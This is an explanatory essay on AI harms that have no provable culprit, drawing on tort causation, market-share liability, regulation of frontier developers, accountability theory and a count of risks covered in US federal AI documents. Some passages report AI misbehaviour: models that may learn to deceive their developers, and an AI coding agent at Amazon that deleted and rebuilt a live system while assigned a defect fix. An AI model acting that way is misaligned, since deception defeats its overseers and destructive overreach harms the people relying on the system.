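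In American federal courts, a claimant must also have standing to sue. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) requires a concrete and particular injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that a judgment would probably put right. A worker's loss of $100 is concrete and large enough to count. But the worker cannot trace the loss to any one employer, and a judgment against one of the 5,000 employers would recover only two cents. Federal judges also turn away grievances that everyone shares, partly because they think elected politicians should deal with them.

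Without strict rules of proof, a million workers could each pick an employer to sue, and an employer with a famous name or a foreign owner would probably attract the most claims. If people are as eager to blame as the experiments by Ames and Fiske suggest, requiring proof of who caused the harm protects defendants from culprit bias, at least in court.

### Risks that fall short of doubling

Sometimes the only evidence of causation is statistical. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people develop a disease, but 30 in every 100,000 do among people who worked with a certain chemical. The relative risk (RR) is 30/20 = 1.5. If the chemical accounts for the difference, it caused 10 of the 30 cases, so the probability that it caused any particular case is 10/30, or one third. In general, this probability is (RR − 1)/RR.

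Civil courts in the United States usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The formula gives a probability that high only if RR is greater than 2. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, reports that some courts therefore let a claimant's case go to a jury if exposure more than doubles the risk. The table applies a strict version of this rule to the chemical and assumes there is no other evidence about any claimant.

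| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 exposed people | Cases the chemical caused | Probability for each claimant | Claimants who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | 33% | None |
| 2.1 | 42 | 22 | 52% | All 42 |
| 10 | 200 | 180 | 90% | All 200 |

The manufacturer pays nothing for the 10 illnesses it caused at a relative risk of 1.5, but at 2.1 it pays for all 42, including 20 it did not cause. Critics of this all-or-nothing result, including the judge Richard Posner, would award damages in proportion to the probability that the product caused the illness. Each of the 30 claimants in the first row would receive a third of their loss, and the manufacturer would pay the equivalent of 10 full awards. According to Green and colleagues, courts had not adopted such a rule for toxic substances as of 2011.

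Courts disagree about whether a doubling of risk is a fixed threshold or a starting point. A claimant may be able to rule out other causes, which raises the probability that the chemical was the cause. Suppose genes account for half of the 20 cases that would occur anyway, and a test shows that a claimant does not carry them. That leaves 10 of those cases and the 10 that the chemical caused, so any relative risk above 1.5 would be enough.

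The formula can also understate how often an exposure causes a disease. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, points out that smoking may cause lung cancer in someone who would have developed it anyway. One third is therefore a minimum. The 30 claimants lose because they cannot prove their case, although nobody has shown that the chemical probably did them no harm. Broadbent was criticising a decision of South Korea's Supreme Court, which had doubted that population studies could establish why a particular smoker had fallen ill. If smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, Broadbent calculates a probability of at least 95% that smoking caused the disease in a typical smoker who has it.

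Many claims about AI and work would fail by the same arithmetic. Suppose AI makes beginners in some occupations 1.5 times as likely to be out of a job. Each jobless beginner could show only a one-third probability that AI was responsible, and would lose even if a single company had supplied all the AI. But an average can hide large differences. Researchers quoted by Green and colleagues note that a relative risk of 1.5 could combine a fivefold risk for 10% of people with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. A claimant from the first group could then show an 80% probability, and one from the second about 9%. Better data on who belongs to which group could turn some hopeless claims into strong ones, as long as the claimants also knew whom to sue.

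### Dividing damages by market share

Courts have occasionally helped claimants who knew what had injured them but not who had made it. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Between 1941 and 1971, about 200 companies made DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer in the patients' daughters after at least 10 or 12 years. Judith Sindell had developed a tumour, but the trial court dismissed her claim because she could not say which company had made her mother's pills.

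Sindell relied on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third person and one of them hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court held both liable unless one could clear himself. In *Summers*, the hunter who fired the shot was certainly a defendant, but only five of the 200 drug companies were parties to Sindell's appeal, and the actual supplier might not have been among them.

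The court adopted a new rule by four votes to three. If the claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it did not make the pills in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

For example, suppose the damages are $1 million and the companies in court had 40%, 30% and 20% of the market. They pay $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000, and the last $100,000 goes unpaid unless someone brings in the remaining makers. If 1,000 women with the same injuries sue, the company with 30% of the market pays $300 million in total. Its pills injured about 300 of them, whose losses add up to about $300 million, so it pays roughly the right total, even though in each case there is a 70% chance that it is paying a woman it never harmed.

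Justice Richardson, in dissent, found that last feature unacceptable. A company could owe damages even though it was "much more likely than not" that it had played no part in the injury. Claimants who could not identify a defendant would also do better than ordinary claimants, whose only possible defendant may have no money.

Market-share liability would be hard to apply to most diffuse harm from AI. Green and colleagues describe a form of vaginal cancer in young women as a "signature disease" of DES, meaning that its presence points to the drug. Joblessness has no such signature, since a young person might be out of work because of AI, high interest rates or a bad interview. The drug companies had used an identical formula, so their pills were equally dangerous, while AI products differ in what they do and how carefully their makers test them. The majority also justified its rule by comparing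 an innocent claimant with negligent companies, but nobody has been negligent in the hiring change.

The number of contributors matters too. Sindell argued that the whole industry was liable because the companies had copied one another's testing and marketing. The court replied that imitation is common in business and is not a joint plan. It also said that an earlier case against six makers of blasting caps, who made up almost the whole American industry, differed from one involving hundreds of producers. If 200 drug companies were too many for industry-wide liability, 5,000 employers would be too.

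The rule might suit some victims of the voice fraud better. A victim might be able to prove that a call used a cloned voice, but not which of five companies' software produced it. If all five had neglected basic safeguards, a court could divide the loss among them by market share. If one had much better safeguards than the others, this division would overcharge it and weaken its reason to stay careful.

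### Legislatures need no defendant

All this explains why courts do little about diffuse harm, but legislatures face different constraints. In a 1984 passage quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a court needs a probability above 50%.

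A dispute over leaded petrol had already tested how much proof an agency needs to regulate. The Clean Air Act allowed the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers challenged the agency's order to reduce lead in petrol every year. According to the opinion on Justia, they did not dispute that lead is poisonous in high concentrations or that petrol engines produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but they argued that no one had proved this lead was making people ill. The court upheld the order. ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* summarises "will endanger" as a precautionary standard that did not require proof of actual harm, so no one had to trace a child's poisoning to a particular source of exhaust.

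Even Justice Richardson, who firmly opposed liability without proof, thought legislators could help the women in *Sindell*. His dissent mentioned a proposal to tax all manufacturers to fund compensation through an administrative tribunal. A government could set up a similar scheme for the million workers, funded by general taxation, without finding that any employer had caused harm.

Public schemes sometimes adopt the courts' standard anyway. Some national insurance schemes accept a cancer as work-related if exposure at work doubled the risk, according to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*. A fund that pays individuals must decide who qualifies, so it faces part of the courts' problem even without a defendant. A training programme open to all beginners would avoid the problem, because it does not matter why any of them is out of work.

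The demand for proof also applies, to some extent, outside court. A rule that restricts 5,000 lawful businesses imposes a burden too, so legislators should have reasonable evidence before they pass it. The evidence on AI and employment is still mixed, but how much evidence legislators need should depend on how heavy the burden is. A ban on AI in hiring would require much more evidence than a survey of how many beginners firms hire, and uncertainty about the effects is a reason to fund the survey. The difficulty of proof therefore explains the lack of lawsuits well, the lack of restrictions less well, and the lack of measurement hardly at all.

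### Whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" bear the cost of a harm. This is the party best able to decide whether prevention is worth the money and to act on that decision.

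Suppose any of three measures would prevent $60 million of the $100 million in voice fraud. Software companies could check that people have agreed to have their voices cloned, at a cost of $5 million. Banks could delay large transfers to new accounts, at a cost of $20 million in staff time and inconvenience. Or households could verify every urgent call from a relative, which would take $80 million worth of their time. If the software companies act, the total cost to society falls from $100 million to $45 million, with $40 million in remaining fraud and $5 million in prevention. The total falls to $60 million if the banks act and rises to $120 million if households do. The duty should therefore fall on the software companies.

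Calabresi's principle appears in both law and AI policy. The *Sindell* majority reasoned that nobody is better placed than a product's maker to find and prevent its faults. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that an AI model may acquire during training a tendency to deceive people, and that its users can generally do little to detect or deal with this. Making users legally responsible would place the duty on people who often cannot carry it out.

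The ability to pay for a harm is separate from the ability to prevent it, though the two often go together. The *Sindell* majority also observed that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Richardson objected that a defendant's wealth is not evidence of fault. Making a rich company pay for a harm it cannot prevent may compensate the victims, but it will not make anybody safer.

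In the hiring change, suppose the tools save each of the 5,000 employers $60,000, or $300 million in total. Keeping the tools out would sacrifice that to save workers $100 million. If a $30 million training programme would prevent $70 million of the workers' losses, the government is the cheapest cost avoider. This helps explain why governments might reasonably restrict fraud but respond to job losses with spending. The fraud produces nothing worth keeping, whereas many diffuse harms are side effects of something useful.

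The same example shows why Calabresi's principle is a weak defence of favouring harms with a culprit. The software companies have the duty even though the fraud ring is the culprit, and the government should pay for the young workers' training even though it has done nothing to them. Calabresi developed the idea partly to criticise a system built on fault, so it would be odd to use it to justify a search for someone at fault. The principle supports assigning a responsible party to every serious harm, and that party may have had no part in causing it.

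A group may be able to avoid a diffuse harm cheaply even when no member can avoid it alone. If entry-level pay falls only after 3,000 employers adopt the tools, an employer who holds back alone gives up $60,000 in savings and helps nobody. Limiting adoption to 2,999 employers would protect everyone's pay, but the other 2,001 would lose about $120 million in savings, more than the $100 million loss the limit would prevent. If the tools saved each employer only $20,000, the limit would cost about $40 million and be worthwhile. Anyone who looked only for an individual able to prevent the harm would miss this option.

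### The few companies at the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. Their concerns include systems that commit crimes on their own, deceive their developers, or help people carry out large cyberattacks and make biological weapons. If such risks are the gravest and are confined to a few companies, supervising those companies is an unusually efficient use of resources. An agency with 200 inspectors could assign 20 to each of ten developers, whereas each inspector would be responsible for 25 companies if the agency had to supervise the 5,000 employers.

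Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend entity-based regulation, which applies rules to a type of company rather than to a product, model or use. As an illustration, they suggest covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. The duties could range from regular disclosure of dangerous capabilities to something like the constant inspection of nuclear power plants, and they do not choose between these.

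The main alternative is to regulate models above a certain size. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding. It did well partly because it used more computing power on each question after training. Caputo (2025) sees a wider problem with such rules. Governments could track the resources and roughly predict the results while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up the first stage of training, but there is growing evidence that this period is ending. A company's annual spending is likely to be a steadier guide than any one model's training.

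Some dangers also have little to do with a particular model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might have a highly capable model that knows nothing secret about biological weapons and a weaker one that has that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a procedural failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can reasonably approve drugs one at a time.

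Special treatment of frontier AI has unusually broad support. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government mostly agree. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that frontier models pose real risks that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate. Three American states have passed frontier safety laws, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Such agreement makes a policy more feasible, and it may have little to do with blame.

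Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that developers might split their spending among several companies to stay under the limit, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few developers the split would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that rules for the largest developers will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller ones. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but they recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which works whoever the attacker is. So even a strong case for supervising a few companies includes a measure that does not depend on identifying a culprit.

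Supervising a few large companies also carries a political risk, because ten companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than 5,000, and each has more to gain from a friendly regulator. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses a proposed self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. The publication lists industry capture among the main criticisms, and suggests that careful design of the body and its relationship with a supervising agency could limit the danger.

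The argument is also a weaker defence of current priorities than it may seem. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare ways to regulate frontier AI, but they do not compare frontier risks with harms such as the loss of entry-level work, and they leave aside AI built for narrow tasks such as processing insurance claims. Their argument would justify giving diffuse harms little attention only if those harms were also less grave or harder to prevent. That is doubtful for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential risk, though nobody has a good estimate of its probability. If most of the 5,000 employers rent their AI from the same few developers, some of the advantages of supervising a small number of companies apply to the hiring change too.

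### Laws that already deal with diffuse harm

A government whose AI law does not cover unemployment may still address it through other policies. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs whether the cause is AI, a recession or a new factory abroad. Competition authorities can challenge a merger of AI companies under laws that never mention AI. If the million workers in the hiring change pay income tax at 20%, the government automatically bears $20 million of their $100 million loss in lost tax revenue. Counting only AI laws therefore overstates the culprit bias, because some of the effort against diffuse harm comes from the budgets of labour and tax departments.

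Another advantage of general laws is that officials do not need to know why someone's income has fallen. A special benefit for victims of AI would bring back the problem of proving causation, and it would treat two people in equal need differently because only one could attribute the loss to AI.

The protection has gaps, however, and several of them involve the harms people fear from AI. Unemployment insurance usually requires a record of past work, so it does little for a graduate whom nobody hires. A minimum wage does not help workers whose pay falls but stays above the minimum. Competition law mainly targets anticompetitive agreements, mergers and abuses of market power, and 5,000 employers who separately buy similar software have done none of these. If they agreed to protect entry-level pay, the agreement itself might break competition law.

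Existing laws would also work less well in a severe disruption than in a mild one. Many governments rely heavily on wage taxes to fund the benefits that would cushion a loss of wages. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, labour's share of income collapses, so the need for support would rise as one of its main sources of funding shrank. A government could tax profits or capital more, but that would require new laws, which the owners of capital would have the money to resist.

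Defenders of the present approach also fear the consequences of broad new mandates to control AI's effects on society. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance, education and other services. The bill defined decisions broadly enough to include the small choices that lead up to a final one. On a literal reading, an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

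Their example involves a small business, but by their own description the bill exempted small businesses, so the problem would have arisen for larger employers. They also accept that a court might have rejected such an absurd reading. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because much of the benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from people who experiment with it in their own work, and paperwork for every use would discourage them. Senior managers would probably take over decisions about AI, and some companies would not use it at all.

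But HB 1709 targeted discrimination, a harm that investigators can often trace to the company that made the decision, so it is an example of overreach in regulating an attributable harm. It would have done nothing about the hiring change, in which no employer treats any applicant unfairly. Measures against that kind of harm can be much simpler. A government could, for instance, give employers a tax credit for each beginner they hire, without requiring them to assess any algorithms. The main drawback would be paying for many beginners whom employers would have hired anyway.

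## The case that too few culprits are named

The first two views accept that nobody can trace the hiring change to a particular employer and differ over what governments should do about such harms. Some critics doubt that the change is untraceable. Developers earned fees from the AI tools and employers saved money, but if everyone calls the result "systemic", neither group has to explain its decisions. On this third view, governments should trace more harms to the people who caused them and check that the people they already blame are the right ones.

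### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected two common answers, holding the person at the top responsible and holding everyone collectively responsible. He preferred to judge each official by what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

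People in large organisations often say that if they hadn't done something, someone else would have. Thompson replies in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient cause. Suppose again that entry-level pay drops once 3,000 employers adopt AI tools, and that 5,000 do. If only 3,000 had adopted them, each would have been necessary. Thompson's test could therefore count all 5,000 as causes, although the but-for test counts none. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think that philosophers have been too quick to find gaps in individual responsibility for joint outcomes.

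Causing a harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. Thompson excuses people who acted in ignorance or under compulsion, but he interprets both excuses narrowly. Executives who did not foresee a particular mistake are still to blame if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. People who say "I had no choice" usually had alternatives that they found unattractive. An employer that would have gone bankrupt without AI tools has a better excuse than one that would have made slightly less profit. Even so, Thompson concedes that after a large disaster, the faults of all the individuals may add up to less than the harm.

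Investigators can often find more responsibility by describing the harm more precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused all the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but easier to say who skipped a safety precaution on the rig. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals and wrote of a "failure of imagination". One of its chairs said that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. Yet its report described senior FBI officials in Washington who had ignored repeated warnings from field officers. Thompson objects that reformers cannot tell which jobs to redesign unless they know who decided what. People sometimes choose an impersonal explanation because it is convenient, as the commission did, though its motive was political unity rather than profit.

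Thompson proposes giving named people the job of monitoring an organisation's structure and correcting its defects. They must be independent and know the organisation well, but these requirements can conflict because inside knowledge often comes from friends who work there. If they neglect the job, it is clear whom to blame for that neglect, even when many people contributed to the disaster itself.

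### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. She and her co-authors applied these barriers to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

The first barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may use it on data that a fourth collected. The second is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. If a system detects tumours with 94% accuracy, its makers can describe each missed tumour as an expected error, although people decided that 94% was good enough. The third is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights over software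 but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does.

Of the barriers to accountability that Cooper and colleagues describe, ownership without liability most directly supports the view that too few culprits are named. They note that companies cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors away from their systems. A harm can then look diffuse because the company responsible for it also controls the evidence. Cooper and colleagues think determined people can weaken these barriers. For example, many computer scientists treated algorithmic discrimination as a fault to correct when they could have dismissed it as unavoidable error.

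Cooper and colleagues also recommend strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. They would impose it on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, much as Calabresi would. But a victim would normally still have to connect the loss to a product, which the workers affected by the hiring change cannot do.

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows how several of these barriers can combine. As Killoran and Park (2026) describe in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm denied care that doctors had approved. They say the company knew that 90% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong, and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the allegation about appeals is right, most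 wrongful denials would never have reached anyone who could trace them.

Killoran and Park agree that an algorithm cannot be morally responsible, but they would not dismiss people who blame one. A complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that an institution gave its staff too little authority over the system, and investigators can start there.

### The nearest human takes the blame

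*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it, to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Media coverage soon focused on the backup driver, who sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the driver. A prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver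 of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The driver did share responsibility for the crash. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, federal investigators at the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The car had detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, and the driver looked back at the road about one second before. But Uber had designed the system to rely on her for emergency braking. The investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency. Elish cites decades of research that found people supervise automation badly and struggle to take over in an emergency. By Thompson's standard, Uber's managers should have expected a driver to stop paying attention, whether or not they could have predicted this crash.

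Uber settled with the victim's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Meyer, 2019). Because the settlement was a civil matter, separate from the driver's criminal conviction, counting only prosecutions would exaggerate how well the company was protected.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and lawyers sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A slow loss of entry-level work should therefore produce few crumple zones.

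AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving each step, could create more such cases. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe an outage at Amazon in December 2025. An AI coding agent assigned to fix a defect deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused 13 hours of disruption. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that nobody could have intervened in time. But somebody could have narrowed the permissions beforehand, so the dispute is about whether that was the engineer's job or the company's.

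### Individual and system explanations

Companies can avoid scrutiny by saying that nobody could have prevented a harm, or that their customers should have. Chater and Loewenstein's *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) is about the second tactic. An "i-frame" policy tries to change individual behaviour, for example by encouraging people to eat less sugar. An "s-frame" policy changes the system in which people choose, for example by taxing sugary drinks.

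Chater and Loewenstein, both behavioural scientists, long favoured i-frame policies. They now consider this a mistake, because the policies have had modest results and led researchers to treat social problems as individual ones. They also argue that companies opposed to systemic change promote individual remedies, presumably in the hope that these will fail. The Communication Initiative's *The I-Frame and the S-Frame* quotes their claim that corporations have spent billions of dollars promoting such remedies.

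There is good evidence that companies use this tactic. *Why media representations of corporations matter for public health policy*, a review of media studies, found that tobacco, alcohol and food companies made nearly the same arguments in the press. Their representatives described consumption as a personal choice and opposed measures such as smoke-free laws and taxes on soft drinks. The review does not show how often the tactic succeeds, and many governments have banned smoking in public places despite it.

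An i-frame response to the hiring change would be to advise young people to learn to use AI. If 100 beginners compete for 80 posts, a course that makes one of them more employable only changes which 20 miss out. Training reduces the total loss only if it leads employers to create more posts or helps beginners find other work.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, apply a similar argument to people who use AI. They object to shaming students and workers for using products that companies market as productivity aids. They also criticise estimates of AI's energy use per query for encouraging people to worry about their own habits instead of data centres. They add that a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes leaves users to check answers that the product presents confidently.

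Maitra and colleagues accept that some users are responsible, such as lawyers who cite cases that an AI system invented. Their main worry, based on studies of climate change, is that blaming users crowds out debate about companies and governments. But shaming users does not always help AI companies. One of their examples is a backlash from Taylor Swift's fans over her alleged use of AI in a music video, which could put customers off buying AI products.

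### Responsibility without guilt

The philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a different reply to people who say no one is to blame. Himmelreich and Lim retell her story of Sandy in *AI and Structural Injustice*. Sandy is a single mother who must leave her flat because a property developer has bought the building. The only flat she can afford is 45 minutes from work, so she spends her savings on a car. The new landlord then demands three months' rent in advance, and Sandy and her children face homelessness. Everyone she dealt with may have acted decently and within the law.

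Young answers that people can share a responsibility to change unjust structures without being guilty of creating them. Unlike guilt, which concerns past actions, this responsibility concerns what people should do next. It also varies from person to person. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young suggested considering how much power someone has over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how strong their interest is in changing it, and how well they can act with others.

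If the loss of entry-level work counts as an injustice, an AI developer has power because it designs the tools and can see how customers use them. It could owe the public regular data on which junior tasks its products take over, but it would not owe damages to each jobless graduate. It could also build tools that help beginners learn instead of only replacing them.

An employer benefits from the change but has little power alone, since forgoing AI would not protect anyone's pay. It could report how many beginners it hires and help pay to train them. If the 5,000 employers split the $30 million cost of the training programme in the earlier example, each would pay $6,000, a tenth of the $60,000 it saves by using AI. But an employer that refused to contribute would keep its $6,000 and still benefit from a better-trained workforce.

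A regulator can act where the employers are stuck. It could require all of them to contribute, and competition authorities could explain how employers may cooperate on training without breaking the law. The regulator should also measure entry-level hiring, and preferably should not be the agency that promotes AI. Thompson points out that before the Gulf oil spill, one American agency both encouraged drilling and policed its safety.

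These duties are vague enough to evade. A developer could publish one uninformative report and say it had done its part. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, argued that forward-looking responsibility cannot stay free of guilt, because people who ought to act and don't eventually deserve blame. That makes Young's idea more useful to a regulator, who can see which developer refused to hand over its data even if nobody can tell which one left a graduate without a job.

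### Hidden culprits or none

People who believe in culprit bias and people who defend the current priorities both accept that some harms have no provable culprit. The third view is that many of those harms do have culprits, but nobody has identified them, sometimes because the culprits control the evidence. Young accepts that there may be nobody to blame, but denies that this frees everyone from responsibility.

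Whether the but-for test identifies a culprit can depend on how many developers supply the market. Suppose the 5,000 employers rent their AI from two developers, which supply 2,500 each, and pay falls once 3,000 employers adopt. If either developer had been absent, only 2,500 employers would have adopted and pay would not have fallen, so each developer is a but-for cause. If five developers supply 1,000 employers each, removing one leaves 4,000 adopters, so none of the five is a but-for cause. Both calculations assume that customers would not switch to a rival. If they would, even the two large developers could say that someone else would have sold the tools.

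Researchers could test this by watching what happens when one developer withdraws a product or sharply raises its price. If its customers start hiring beginners again while other employers do not, the developer's decisions matter. If the customers buy from a rival and their hiring stays the same, competition between many firms is more likely to be the cause.

Payroll records matched with data on AI purchases would show how concentrated the harm is among employers. If the 5,000 employers contributed equally, any 50 of them would account for 1% of the loss, or $1 million. If the 50 largest accounted for 60%, each would have caused $1.2 million of it on average, and a regulator could reasonably start with them. Researchers have done something similar for climate change by tracing emissions to large fuel producers.

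Neither test would show that anyone was at fault. Investigators would need internal documents to find out whether managers expected the damage and rejected a cheap way to reduce it. If they did, the hiring change had culprits all along. If the documents show thousands of managers who each had little influence and no affordable alternative, searching further for culprits would mostly produce scapegoats.

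## Which AI risks policy documents cover

Before explaining why governments neglect diffuse harms from AI, we need to check whether they do. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues tested part of this in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) by measuring how many US federal documents about AI discuss each of 24 risks, and in how much detail.

### Scoring 684 documents

The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 of them. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a pilot comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Hung and colleagues kept the 684 federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment,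 fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

For each risk, a document scored 1 if it never mentioned the risk, 2 if it gave the risk a few sentences at most, and 3 if it described explicit measures, typically in a paragraph or more. The document had to discuss the risk itself. A bill that created an AI office, for example, would not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explained how such an office might fail.

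The table shows the results for seven risks. The mentions include the documents with detailed coverage.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
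| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting) | 9 | 1 |

An appendix to the paper swaps the descriptions of the first two risks, so these figures follow the labels. The contrast with the other five risks would hold either way, because both are forms of misuse.

On average, 55 documents cover each kind of misuse in detail, compared with about two for each of the other five risks. The widest gap listed here is between fraud and power centralisation, at 62 to 1. Federal documents mention fraud about eight times as often as power centralisation, and a document that mentions fraud is about eight times as likely to discuss it in detail. The other five risks received 120 mentions and 11 detailed discussions. At fraud's rate, there would have been about 47.

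Some of the five risks are less diffuse than others. Data centres have owners, and power centralisation by definition benefits particular companies or groups. If having a known party were enough to attract regulation, these two risks should get more coverage than they do. Their low counts are consistent with the view that governance names too few culprits, but another reason may be that it is hard to write rules against a company that has grown powerful lawfully.

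Franklin (2026) reached a similar result with a different set of texts in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*. The paper scored 21 governance instruments on 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments hardly addressed economic and societal risks at all.

### Comparing coverage with severity

Uneven coverage could reflect differences in how serious the risks are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, provides a rough measure of severity for the same 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

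For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would take no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

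Even with those efforts, experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks. It was 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, for cyberattacks and weapons, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralisation. The last three are mostly diffuse. Experts gave environmental harm the same chance of catastrophe as cyberattacks and weapons, but only two federal documents cover environmental harm in detail, compared with 48 for cyberattacks and weapons.

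There is weak evidence that tractability does not explain the gap of 48 documents to 1. Defenders of current priorities could argue that governments know how to stop hackers but not how to stop power from concentrating. The study did not measure how tractable each risk was, but its two scenarios allow a rough comparison. Experts thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from 21% to 12% for cyberattacks and weapons, and from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. If the measures cost about the same, they would be nearly as worthwhile against power centralisation. However, nobody specified the costs, and each expert may have imagined different policies.

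The $100 billion threshold may also make economic risks look worse than they are. If a billion workers each lost $100, as in the hypothetical hiring change, the total would reach $100 billion and count as a catastrophe. The scale equates this loss with a million deaths, which implies a value of $100,000 per life, while US agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm.

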